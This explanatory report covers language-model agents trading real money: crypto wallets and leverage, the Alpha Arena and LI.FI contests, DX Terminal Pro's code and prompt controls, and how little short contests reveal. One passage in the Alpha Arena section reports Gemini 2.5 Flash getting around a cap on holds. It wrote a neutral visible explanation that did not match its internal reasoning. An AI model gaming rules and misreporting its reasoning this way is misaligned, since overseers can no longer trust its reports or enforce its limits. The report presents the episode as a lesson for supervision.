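# AI agents trading real money without human approval: experiments, harms and governance

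## Stablecoins, wallets and leverage: what an AI trader is given

A trading agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools that let it place orders or move funds repeatedly without a new instruction from a person. Since 2025, developers have let such agents trade on live markets with funded accounts. Some projects were public contests that gave each model a few thousand dollars to trade, while in others thousands of users put up their own money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents were routinely holding and moving real money in public markets by the middle of 2026, and companies such as Robinhood, Coinbase and Binance have opened accounts to them.

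Most of the early experiments used cryptocurrency markets rather than stock exchanges, so this section explains the money, accounts and contracts involved.

### Money and keys

A cryptocurrency is a digital token whose ownership is recorded by a network of computers on a shared public ledger called a blockchain. Most cryptocurrencies swing widely in price, but a stablecoin's issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The main example in the trading experiments is USDC, whose issuer holds dollar assets in reserve to back the tokens. Airre and Lijour's *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents* also describes stablecoins backed by other crypto assets or by derivatives, and "algorithmic" stablecoins, which have no outside collateral and rely on automatic changes in supply. Algorithmic stablecoins have a history of collapses. The paper puts the value of all stablecoins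 at more than $305 billion. The GENIUS Act, a US law, requires issuers to report on their reserves every month and to have an accounting firm examine them.

A wallet is software that holds a private key, a long secret number. The blockchain does not record who people are and accepts a transaction if the right key has signed it, so whoever controls the key controls the funds. Hyperliquid's *How to start trading*, a guide for new users of a large crypto exchange, warns them never to share their private key. In practice, giving an agent money means letting its software use a key.

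A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to its code. Decentralised exchanges use such programs, or a purpose-built blockchain, to run a market without a company holding customers' money. On Uniswap, traders swap one token for another against a pool of tokens held in a smart contract. Hyperliquid uses an order book (a running list of offers to buy and sell), as a stock exchange does, but keeps it on its own blockchain, where every order, cancellation and trade is public.

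### Leverage and liquidation

Much of the trading on Hyperliquid is in perpetual futures. An ordinary future pays out on a set date according to the price of some asset. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (2026), defines a perpetual contract as one with no fixed expiration date. Without that date, a regular "funding" payment between traders keeps the contract's price near the asset's, according to Katten's *Perpetual Futures Come Onshore*. When the contract trades above the asset's price, traders who bet on a rise (the longs) pay those who bet on a fall (the shorts), and when it trades below, the shorts pay the longs. On Hyperliquid this happens every hour, according to its *Contract specifications*. The trader never owns the coin and puts up only part of the position's value, in USDC. Leverage is the size of the position divided by the money put up.

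A hypothetical agent with 1,000 USDC opens a long position with tenfold leverage in a coin that costs $100. The position is 100 coins, worth $10,000, so the account loses $100 for each dollar the coin falls. Under the rules in Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, the account must hold a minimum amount, called the maintenance margin, which is 2.5% of the position's value for a coin with a maximum leverage of twenty. At a price of about $92.31, the agent has $231 left, which is exactly the minimum. If the price falls further, the exchange liquidates the position by sending an order to sell all 100 coins at whatever price the market will pay. By then the coin has fallen 7.7% and the agent has lost 77% of its money, leaving out fees and funding. If buyers are scarce and the price falls below about $91.53 before the sale goes through, a backstop fund takes over the position and the agent loses the remaining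 collateral too. Without leverage, the same 1,000 USDC would buy ten coins, the 7.7% fall would cost $77, and nobody could force a sale.

At fivefold leverage, this coin would have to fall about 18% to trigger liquidation. Barton and colleagues also found a median leverage of five in 6,400 closed positions held by agents on Hyperliquid's markets between June and July 2026. The median was the same in calm and volatile markets, but it changed with the "risk tolerance" slider that each user set in advance. Of those positions, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of the gross losses. Most of the accounts were simulated, trading at live prices without real money. The simulator liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have, so real accounts with the same settings would presumably have fared worse.

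### One order from start to finish

Alpha Arena was a contest in which six language models each traded $10,000 on Hyperliquid. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, an October 2025 account by the contest's organiser, Nof1, reproduces one real order in full.

Every two to three minutes, Nof1's software assembled a prompt, the text a model receives as input. At 10:10 a.m. New York time on October 19, the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed a bitcoin price of $107,982.50, recent prices at three-minute intervals, a set of technical indicators, an account value of $10,258.87 and an open position in another coin. After about a page of reasoning, the model returned a structured action, a short block of named fields that ordinary code can read. The fields specified a purchase of 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, with a stop loss (a price at which to sell to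 limit losses) of $106,361 and a profit target of $111,000. They also contained a confidence of 0.72 and a few sentences of justification. No money had moved yet, since the model had only produced text.

What happens to that text depends on the harness, which is everything around the model: the prompt, data feed, tools, limits, order checks and logs. Code in the harness turns the action into an order or rejects it. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes these checks in DX Terminal Pro, a 2026 event in which agents traded their users' ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain). The code rejected malformed actions, tokens that weren't on an approved list, trades larger than the balance or the user's cap, and trades whose price might slip too far from the expected one. *AllPath* (2026), a paper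 on a personal trading agent, argues that such checks should be in code rather than in the prompt because "whether an order exceeds a risk cap is arithmetic."

The order must then be signed with a key, but the owner of a Hyperliquid account need not hand over the main one. Hyperliquid's *Nonces and API wallets* explains that a master account can approve a second key, called an "agent wallet", to sign on its behalf. Each signed message carries a number that works only once, so nobody can copy the message and submit it again. The help page of TabTrader, a trading app, adds that an agent wallet can trade but cannot withdraw. In DX Terminal Pro, the agent's key could likewise only swap tokens inside a user's vault. A thief with such a key cannot simply send the money away, but either the thief or the model can still ruin the account with bad trades.

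The venue then fills the order. Claude's purchase went through at $108,026, $43.50 above the price in the prompt. Part of such a gap is the normal cost of buying immediately, and part can arise because the market moves while the model is still writing. The account now had a position of about $67,000 on roughly $3,350 of collateral, with a liquidation price of $103,972, 3.8% below the purchase price. The new balance and position went into the next prompt, and the loop began again. The model held the position for 15 hours and 44 minutes, through 443 consecutive evaluations, until bitcoin had risen 2.8% to the profit target and the position closed automatically. Assuming a sale at the target price, the gain before fees was about $1,840, or 18% of the whole account's value at the start of the trade.

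### Why the experimenters went to crypto

Nof1 gave practical reasons for its choice. Crypto markets never close, so observers can watch the models' decisions at any hour. The data is plentiful, and outsiders can check on the blockchain that each trade took place as described. Hyperliquid was also easy to connect to. Nof1 used leverage because it makes gains and losses arrive sooner and puts a model's risk management under strain. It used real money because it regarded paper trading as a useful baseline that misses much of what goes wrong in execution. For example, the simulator behind most of the Hyperliquid accounts that Barton and colleagues studied filled every order at the current market price and charged no funding.

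Accounts are also easy to open. Marino and Juels (2026) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that a blockchain address needs only a pair of keys, which software can generate without a person present. Hyperliquid also lets users log in with an email address and a six-digit code. TabTrader's instructions call for a deposit of only $5 before a user can create an agent wallet. The same stablecoins can pay for other things, for example through x402, a standard that lets websites charge software for each request.

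A bank or broker account is different because transactions go through an institution. The institution has to know who the customer is, and it can delay a suspicious payment, freeze the account and sometimes reverse a completed transaction. Marino and Juels call this a chokepoint, and their worry about agents with crypto is largely that the chokepoint is gone. They write that blockchain accounts can never be frozen, which is too strong for stablecoins, since the issuer of USDC can freeze tokens at a given address. They also grant that some control remains where people exchange crypto for ordinary money or leave their keys with a company. Terry Duffy, who runs the US futures exchange operator CME Group, complained in October 2026 that Hyperliquid's users are not identified, saying "we don't even know who's on the platform", according to Asianet Newsable's *HYPE Climbs As Hyperliquid Gets A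 Regulated Gateway*.

Perpetual futures were an offshore product for years. Gibson Dunn's *Perpetual Contracts* (2026) describes how they came to trade on US-regulated exchanges after a CFTC order of May 29, 2026. An agent can now find this kind of leverage on exchanges that check customers' identities.

### Three levels of human control

The tightest arrangement is per-trade approval, in which a person must accept each order the agent proposes before it goes out. This catches a strange order only if the person reads it. Hyperliquid's trading page shows human users a confirmation prompt for every order, with a box marked "Don't show this again". Because an agent may act at any hour of the night, its user would be strongly tempted to tick a similar box. If the user approves an order an hour late, the price may have moved enough to make it a different trade.

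Most of the experiments use a mandate, a set of goals and limits that the user gives the agent in advance. Code enforces the limits regardless of what the model writes. In DX Terminal Pro, for example, users set a maximum trade size and a tolerance for price slippage, and they could pause the agent or change its strategy, but they could not pick individual trades. Airre and Lijour give a more formal version for payments, in which a mandate fixes the purpose, permitted recipients, spending limit, allowed networks and expiry date. The spending limit covers the new payment plus what the agent has already spent in the period. Otherwise, an agent with a $100 cap on each payment could empty the account through repeated $99 payments. In their design, routine payments go through automatically, but anything above the mandate's ceiling needs a person's share of the signing key.

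The loosest arrangement is a mandate with no effective limit, and it can look much like the one above. DX Terminal Pro let users cap trade size anywhere from 5% to 100%, and a cap of 100% has no effect. More often, the limit exists only as words in the prompt. Barton and colleagues tested something close to this by requiring models to calculate and state a position's distance from liquidation before opening it. The models did so in 45% of entries but chose the same sizes anyway. Positions with the statement were liquidated more often than those without it (5.8% against 1.2%), which Barton and colleagues attribute to the statement tending to accompany aggressive trades. The comparison does not show that the calculation caused harm, but it gives little support to the idea that a reminder restrains a model. Alpha Arena also came close to having no effective limit. The models chose their own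 position sizes and leverage, and their possible losses were small mainly because each had only $10,000.

A mandate can also loosen over time. The agent in *AllPath*, which ran on a paper account both with and without human approval, revises its own trading rules. A bad revision can affect many later orders before anyone reviews it.

### How this differs from older trading algorithms

Trading without human approval of each trade is not new. Banks and trading firms have run automated strategies for decades, and any program can use Hyperliquid's agent wallets, including market-making software that sends thousands of orders and cancellations a second, far too many for a person to approve. Language models are much slower. Nof1's were called once every few minutes, so they could not compete on speed.

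Older trading programs do a narrower job than AI agents. A rule-based algorithm might sell when a price crosses a threshold, or split a large order into small pieces to avoid moving the market. The survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) describes classical execution methods as optimising costs and risks under predefined models, whereas some recent systems take an incomplete instruction in plain language, ask for the missing details and turn it into a standard order. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast with the machine-learning models that many funds use, which output a forecast of a price or a return. An agent runs a whole loop, taking in information, storing experience, reasoning, trading and adjusting to the outcome. Xia and colleagues call the conventional forecasting models black boxes too, so opacity does not distinguish agents from them.

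Ordinary language matters more, because wording that would have no effect on an older program can change what an agent does. Before the launch of DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of the model's reasoning that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%, with the same model, wording and market. An engineer can work out what a rule-based program will do with a given price by reading it, but has to run a language model many times and count how often it does each thing.

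An agent that reads news or messages is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model mistakes someone else's text for an instruction from its user. Nof1 gave its models only numbers in the first season, which removed most of this risk. Many other agents read text freely and can do much more than buy and sell. Coinbase's AgentKit, one of the toolkits that Marino and Juels list, lets an agent create wallets, send tokens to any address and put new smart contracts on a blockchain.

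## Alpha Arena: six models with $10,000 each

Nof1, an American AI lab that studies trading, ran the first season of Alpha Arena from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Each of six models received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid in six cryptocurrencies: bitcoin, ether, SOL, BNB, DOGE and XRP. Four models were American (OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max). All six had the same instructions, the same data and a single goal, to maximise profit. No person approved or overrode a trade.

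Every two to three minutes, each model received a prompt containing only numbers about the market and its account, and could buy, sell short, hold or close. It had no news or tools, and the only record it saw of its earlier decisions was the exit plan attached to each open position. It couldn't add to a position or reduce it, only close it in full. Each model made roughly 8,000 to 12,000 decisions over the season, nearly all of them to do nothing.

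In its October 2025 post, Nof1 wrote that it expected none of the models to do well and that early successes might be luck. It was more interested in the models' default behavior, such as how much they would risk and whether they would follow simple risk rules.

### Real money or paper trading

Nof1's case for real money is that paper trading leaves out problems of execution, accountability and adverse selection. Adverse selection is the tendency of an order to go through just when the person on the other side knows something the trader doesn't, and a simulator has nobody on the other side. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which six models each traded a real $10,000 account on the prediction market Kalshi, gives an example of the execution problem. The exchange often rejected the models' orders because nobody would trade at their price, whereas four newer models on paper accounts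 had every order filled. *Prediction Arena* advises against comparing the two groups, partly for this reason.

Using real money adds actual fills, fees and failed transactions after the model has written its order, and a public record that outsiders can check. It makes no difference to the model itself, which receives the same kind of text whether or not the money is real. Orders of this size can't show what would happen if an agent traded enough to move the price.

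Another argument for live contests is that models have been trained on information about past markets. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* points out that a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 already has information about what happened that month. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured this by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero.

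This argument supports using live prices, but paper trading has those too. A developer can run fifty paper accounts of the same model side by side and see how much they diverge. Nof1 ran one funded account per model, which gave it realistic execution but very little repetition.

### The bitcoin trade in dollars

Claude Sonnet 4.5's bitcoin purchase on October 19 shows how much risk the rules allowed. The model took a $66,976 position at $108,026 per bitcoin, which was 20 times the collateral set aside for it and 6.5 times the whole account of $10,259.

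| Bitcoin price | Change from purchase price | Gain or loss before fees | Share of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| $111,000 (profit target) | +2.8% | +$1,844 | +18% |
| $106,361 (stop loss) | −1.5% | −$1,032 | −10% |
| $103,972 (liquidation) | −3.8% | −$2,513 | −24% |

A liquidation would have cost about a quarter of the account, because only the collateral for that trade was at risk. The stop loss would normally have closed the position well before that. But the stop was only $1,665 below the purchase price, and the prompt gave bitcoin's average four-hour range as $1,146. A price drop in a single afternoon could therefore have triggered the stop and lost a tenth of the account's value.

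Claude allotted 40% of its free cash to the trade, applied 20x leverage, and correctly calculated that a stop 1.5% below the price in the prompt would put $997 at risk. The actual figure was $1,032 because the purchase went through at a slightly higher price. Claude described the exposure as "calculated" but gave no argument for the 40% or the 20x leverage.

The account also held $12,387 worth of XRP, bought with eightfold leverage. The exit plan for that position was to close it if bitcoin fell below $105,000, so Claude's two positions were largely one bet. If both had hit their stops, the account would have lost about $2,120, or 21%.

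Bitcoin rose instead, and the account was worth $12,296 just before the trade closed. Claude finished the season two weeks later with about half that amount.

### How the first season ended

There are two sets of final results. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports the balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted when the contest ended. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives each model's profit or loss, which the table converts into a balance.

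| Model | ForkLog | Protos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |
| Total | $42,298 | $43,171 |

Neither outlet explains the difference, which reverses the ranking of Gemini and Grok. The six models together lost $17,702 of their $60,000 (29.5%) by ForkLog's figures and $16,829 (28%) by Protos' figures.

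The results also depended heavily on when the season ended. On October 27, a week before the end, two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, had both doubled their money. Over the next week, Qwen lost at least 39% of its balance and DeepSeek at least 48%. Qwen took the lead only "at the very end", according to Azhang's closing post.

Protos reports that each model made money on only 25% to 30% of its trades. A trader can break even at that rate if the average win is about 2.3 to 3 times the average loss, and Qwen and DeepSeek must have achieved roughly that ratio. Fees took a large share of what they earned. Qwen paid $1,654, the most of any model, although an overview in Chinese, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), counts only 43 trades. Qwen paid about $38 a trade and Gemini less than $6, because fees grow with the size of the position and Qwen took the largest positions.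 Gemini traded 238 times, but its $1,331 in fees made up less than a quarter of its loss, and the rest came from bad trades.

Nof1 put more weight on the habits it had seen in trial runs. Claude rarely bet on prices falling, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so often. Qwen reported the highest confidence in its trades and GPT-5 the lowest. These scores appeared unrelated to how the trades turned out, even though Nof1's prompt told the models to tie the size of a position to their confidence.

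It is less clear that such habits come from the models themselves. Sina's overview notes that the contest can't separate a model's own tendencies from the effect of the risk rules in the prompt. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, suspects that the habits only reflect each model's bias towards certain words. Barton and colleagues later found that frontier models' trading decisions were indistinguishable in replay.

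### What went wrong in development

Nof1 found the clearest faults before the season began. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Although the prompts explained the order, several models read the prices from oldest to newest, so a falling price looked like a rising one. Another version used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, and some models became indecisive. Both problems disappeared once Nof1 noticed them and changed the wording, but an agent with a new data feed and no one watching could trade for days while reading prices in the wrong order.

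Models also had trouble with their own plans. GPT-5 made an exit depend on an "EMA20 reclaim" (roughly, the price climbing back above its recent average) and at a later call was unsure how to apply the phrase. A smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.70 and set a target of "+0.5% (4,477.47)", although a 0.5% gain would have been about 4,486. It later noticed the mismatch, hesitated and held instead of taking the profit. In the first season, a model had to interpret each plan without the reasoning that had produced it, and Nof1 thinks more context might fix some of these problems.

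Trading costs dominated the early results because the models kept taking tiny gains that fees wiped out. Nof1 responded by requiring an exit plan for every trade, encouraging fewer and larger positions, and introducing leverage. Fewer trades meant lower fees, but larger, leveraged positions made each mistake more expensive.

One failure involved Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model that Nof1 used for testing. In one version of the harness, a model could not choose "hold" more than three times in a row. It could also set a new trading plan, and it had to fill in a one-line "think" field that observers could see. After three holds, Gemini wrote in its internal reasoning that a fourth was not allowed. It then set a new trading plan, wrote a neutral justification in the visible field and went back to holding. Nof1 describes this as gaming the rule and classifies it as deception because the visible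 explanation did not match the internal reasoning.

The rule was a poor one, because holding may well have been the right decision and a cap on holds pushes a model to trade for no reason. Nof1 describes a single episode and does not say how often it happened. But the method would work just as well against a sensible rule. For instance, a model could get around a limit on order size by splitting one large order into five. The mismatch between the two explanations matters more for supervision, because a person who read only the "think" field would have seen an ordinary change of plan.

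### Season 1.5 and the long wait for Season 2

Nof1 started a new season on November 20, 2025, with $320,000 at stake, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). For about two weeks, eight models traded tokens that tracked the Nasdaq 100 index and the share prices of US technology companies such as Nvidia and Tesla. Each model had four $10,000 accounts, one for each version of the contest. Sina's overview lists a baseline version, a defensive version with strict stop losses, a version that showed each model its rivals' balances and rankings, and a version with looser limits on leverage.

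Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together they all lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining an average of 12.11% across its four accounts. Most of that came from a 34.59% gain in the version with visible rivals, so its other three accounts must have averaged about 4.6%. Grok made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt, or about a hundred a day. A Qwen model had won the first season with 43 trades.

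Each model had only one account per version, so the results can't establish whether seeing the rankings made Grok more patient. Nof1 would have needed several accounts for each combination of model and version to separate the effect of a version from luck. The design was still better than the first season's, because it varied the instructions while the models and the market stayed the same.

Azhang told Bloomberg in May 2026 that simply giving a language model money and letting it trade was "not a thing yet", and that models needed very sophisticated software around them to have a chance. Nof1's planned business is software that lets ordinary traders build agents, so he has a financial interest in the second claim. The SUI Group, which co-led a $15 million funding round for Nof1 that month, announced that Season 2 would feature Nof1's own models, with web search and longer reasoning, and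 that a consumer platform would follow. By late November 2026, Season 2 had not begun, but Robinhood, Coinbase and Binance had opened accounts to agents.

### LI.FI's two contests

In 2026, LI.FI, a company whose software routes crypto trades between blockchains, ran a smaller contest, described in *We let 5 LLMs trade crypto autonomously, and the result shocked us*. It gave five newer models 1,000 USDC each to trade for a week, with a decision every half hour. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first. MiniMax M2.5 gained 3.81%, Grok 4.1 Fast came third and GPT-5.4 gained 2.14%. Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.4% ahead on the third day but finished with a loss of 11.75% after 38 trades. In one three-hour stretch, it moved about $350 from ether into a token called AERO because trading volume on one blockchain had surged, then from AERO into PEPE because the surge had faded.

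LI.FI's own numbers don't support its conclusion that trading less led to better results, or the "near-perfect negative correlation" it describes. Grok made two trades and GPT six, but both finished behind MiniMax, which made eight. The pattern comes almost entirely from one model, Claude.

MiniMax finished second with the help of a fault that kept it from selling ether while the price rose. The model attempted 93 trades and 85 of them failed. Nearly all of the failures were attempts to sell ether, and on the sixth day it tried every half hour for 14 hours. A simulator that filled every order would have sold the ether early and never revealed the problem, which is a strong argument for testing with real money. The result also shows that leaderboards can mislead, because MiniMax finished ahead of three agents that could exit their positions, yet in a falling market the same fault would have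 left it stuck with growing losses. After more than twenty failures, its log recorded a successful sale and a portfolio held entirely in USDC. LI.FI reproduces the entry but does not say whether blockchain records confirm it.

The second contest began on July 15, 2026. Under the rules in LI.FI's *Agents of Wall Street*, versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and GLM each had $1,000 to trade tokenised stocks (blockchain tokens tied to share prices) for seven days without leverage. Cryptoast's *Agents of Wall Street* (2026) reports that all five were losing money on the fifth day, from 1.32% for Grok to 15.89% for GPT. By the end only Grok had made a profit, which Cryptoast's *Trading crypto* (2026) puts at $3.69, or about 0.37%. Grok kept the stocks it picked at the start all week, and they recovered in the last two days.

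LI.FI described GPT as a "cautious pragmatist" after the first contest because it kept most of its money in stablecoins. In the July contest, GPT had lost more than any other model by the fifth day. The assets were different and the model versions may have been too, but a description that doesn't hold from one contest to the next is of little use to someone choosing an agent.

### How much skill a few weeks can reveal

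Ross wrote a program that traded the first season's six coins at random, with leverage and frequency similar to the models'. About 10% of the random accounts did as well as the best model had done at the peak in late October. If six such accounts were independent, the chance that at least one would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The real figure is probably lower, because accounts that trade the same coins at the same time tend to rise and fall together, but it was still not surprising that at least one model had doubled its money.

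These contests were too short to rule out luck unless a model had a very high Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the return on cash, divided by how much that return fluctuates. If the annual Sharpe ratio is S, the expected t-statistic after T years is about S × √T, and researchers usually want at least 2 before they rule out luck. A strategy with a good Sharpe ratio of 1 therefore needs four years. Over seventeen days, or 0.047 years, it would need a ratio above 9. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) points out that a firm making thousands of trades a day can gather enough evidence in months, because many small bets average out. By comparison, Claude made 38 trades in the first season.

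Forecasting contests have a similar problem. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, calculates that it would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions to reliably detect the small differences it expects between a good model and the market consensus.

Luck also affects the results because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Wang measured this in simulated trading of US stocks, with six models and 91 runs. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 market was 8.7 points. These agents traded once a week without leverage, so luck presumably mattered much more in Alpha Arena. A live contest also can't be rerun under the same market conditions with another seed.

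The rankings are consistent with luck playing a large part. DeepSeek came second in Alpha Arena's first season, but it came last, with a loss of 15.1%, when HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* had ten models trade currencies for six weeks in 2026. Qwen came first in both, with a gain of 9.9% in the HKU test. Its two wins are some evidence of skill, but it made 1,418 trades in Season 1.5 between them, and the model versions differed.

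The claim that most models lose money is better supported than any ranking of them. Bloomberg cites a comparison of 11 trading contests by the blog Flat Circle, which found that the median model made a profit in only two. Wang's results are consistent with this. In the median run, exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained 78% of the return, and no run had a significant alpha, the part of the return that such exposure can't explain. None of Wang's six models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the results don't show what the strongest could do. The public evidence also has a selection effect, because someone with a profitable agent has little reason to enter it in a contest. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, told his readers that when such strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while."

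### What the contests show about safety

Short contests are better evidence of danger than of profit, because one clear failure shows that failure is possible. Nof1 needed only a short record to learn that a model can misread a price series or work around a rule. The absence of failures is much weaker evidence of safety. If an agent makes *n* independent trades without breaking a rule, the true rate of violations could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That upper limit would be 8% for 38 trades and 1.3% for Gemini's 238. At Gemini's pace of 14 trades a day, a 1.3% rate means more than sixty violations a year. The trades were also not really independent, since they all took place in the same market during the same few weeks.

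Account balances are weak evidence of whether an agent keeps to its limits, so it makes more sense to check its trades. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) checked the trades of four agents built by their own company. The study covers 2,627 closed positions over six and a half months, 18% of them with real orders on Hyperliquid. The agents kept 97.5% of their gross losses within the stops they had declared, and the agent that lost money followed its rules about as well as the others. Much of this compliance was due to the software, because the models only proposed trades and an engine executed the exits. A contest that ended on August 12 would have missed the worst lapse, which also occurred in the engine. From August 13 to 25, a configuration setting switched off the automatic stop losses and profit targets.

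Wang found that models can follow a simple rule in the prompt. An instruction to keep 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or hostile reduced the share of stocks held by an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna by 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs. Barton and colleagues found no such effect when they made models state how far a position was from liquidation, probably because the cash rule required an action and theirs required only a calculation. Neither test gave the model a reason to evade the rule, whereas the cap on holding gave Gemini 2.5 Flash one.

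The organisers of Alpha Arena and of LI.FI's first contest ruled out human intervention, so nobody tested whether a person could notice a fault and stop the agent in time. MiniMax's failed sales, for example, went on for 14 hours.

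## DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents trading their users' money

In DX Terminal Pro, which ran from February 26 to March 18, 2026, agents traded users' money, whereas the $10,000 accounts in Alpha Arena belonged to the organiser. Users funded 3,505 accounts, called vaults, each with its own agent. All the agents used the same model, so the event also showed how thousands of copies of one model behave in a single market.

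The operator was DX Research Group (DXRG), a company that builds experimental markets for AI agents. Its staff (Barton and colleagues) published both of the main papers on the event, in April and September 2026. Anyone can check the trades and the users' settings on the blockchain, but the figures on prompts, reasoning and rejected orders come from the company's own logs. The September paper reports the users' losses and withdraws three of the group's earlier findings.

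### A closed market of 12 tokens

The vaults held ether, so their dollar value moved with the price of ether even when the agents made no trades. More than 1,500 people had deposited over $6.1 million by launch day, according to DXRG (2026), and deposits eventually reached 4,984 ether.

The agents traded 12 new memecoins, tokens with no business or asset behind them, in Uniswap pools on Base, a blockchain created by Coinbase. Only the agents could trade in those pools. Under the rules DXRG announced, the token with the lowest market value would be eliminated at set intervals, starting on the seventh day. The company called this "reaping". The money in the eliminated token's pool would be used to buy the leading token, and holders of the eliminated token would receive some of the leading one as compensation. The last remaining token would then open to public trading.

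Every agent ran on a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. The harness called it 12 to 15 times an hour and each time required it to choose exactly one of buy, sell or observe (do nothing). Over 21 days this came to 7.5 million calls and about 300,000 on-chain actions, or one action for every 25 calls. Trading volume was about $20 million. Each swap carried a 2.3% fee, so fees must have totaled roughly $460,000, and a token had to rise 4.8% for an agent to break even after buying and selling it.

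Users set their agents' mandates with five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk preference, trade size, holding style and diversification. They could also write strategies in ordinary language, with a priority and an expiry date for each. They couldn't choose individual trades, but they could withdraw ether the agent hadn't invested or order an emergency sale of the holdings. The launch announcement said "This isn't supposed to be safe" and warned depositors that they could lose everything.

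### Text in the prompt and limits in code

DX Terminal Pro had controls that only shaped the model's choices and others that it had no way around.

| Control | Where it operated | Could the model ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Five sliders | Prompt | Yes |
| Users' written strategies | Prompt | Yes |
| Waiting times between trades in the same token | Prompt | Yes |
| Maximum trade size and price slippage | Code that checked each order | No |
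| Permitted tokens and available balance | Code that checked each order | No |
| Ban on withdrawals by the agent's key | Smart contract holding the vault | No |

Two settings had similar names, which could mislead a user. The "Trade Size" slider set text in the agent's prompt, while the maximum trade size was a limit in code. Agents with the slider at 1 typically spent about 2% of their available ether on a trade, and agents with it at 5 spent about 95%. But if the user had left the maximum at 100%, the code did not stop an agent with the slider at 1 from spending all its available ether.

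The agent's key could not change the settings either, so the agent couldn't raise its own trade limit. But the limit applied to each trade separately, and the prompt expressed it as a share of the ether still available. With a 10% limit, 22 full-size purchases in a row would leave less than a tenth of the original ether, and an agent could make that many in under two hours. The prompt asked agents to wait about 20 minutes before buying more of the same token, but they could buy a different one at the next call.

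The sliders influenced behavior. Agents at the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of calls, compared with 16.8% at the highest. When a user's written strategy conflicted with a slider, agents in DX Terminal Pro mostly followed the slider. In DXRG's next system, which had the same five sliders, agents often traded far more than the frequency slider allowed because the written strategy called for it. Whether a slider works as a firm limit depends on how the operator wrote the prompt.

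Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid transactions settled. They excluded orders that the software could not read or that failed any of its checks, such as forbidden trades. The figure shows that the software built transactions the blockchain would accept. It does not measure whether the trades were wise. A vault could lose most of its money by buying tokens just before they collapse, even if all of its transactions settled.

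Other experiments also support enforcing limits in code. *Prediction Arena* capped each market at 15% of the account and checked that the model could afford each trade. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Forecasting* that these were the only risk controls that held, and that the models frequently ignored risk guidance in the prompt. Their own trading agent keeps its limits outside the model, which gave them a reason to emphasise this finding.

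*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a controlled comparison, found more mixed results. It had Claude models quote prices to buy and sell in a simulated market, where an agent can accidentally trade with itself if a new order matches one of its old ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced that to 2 of 30, and a set of coded checks reduced it to zero. The reminder had no detectable effect on how much Sonnet traded, while the checks cut its completed trades by about 15%. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which rarely traded with itself anyway, the reminder had no detectable benefit and cut completed trades by about a fifth.

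Most of the 15% came from a rule unrelated to self-trading. Of the 89 Sonnet orders that the checks rejected, 63 broke a limit on how many price levels an agent could quote, and only 16 would have been trades with itself. A developer could keep the self-trading check, which worked, and loosen the limit on price levels. The absence of self-trades is also little evidence about the model, since the code rejected every such order before it could become a trade. Nandi and colleagues also found that the simpler checks rejected an order for 60 units but accepted six orders for 10 units at the same price. A cap on the total closed this gap.

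Xia and colleagues found that published designs for trading agents often mention limits outside the model but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce. DX Terminal Pro is unusual because it has a published list of which limits were in code and which were only in the prompt.

### Invented rules and misread numbers

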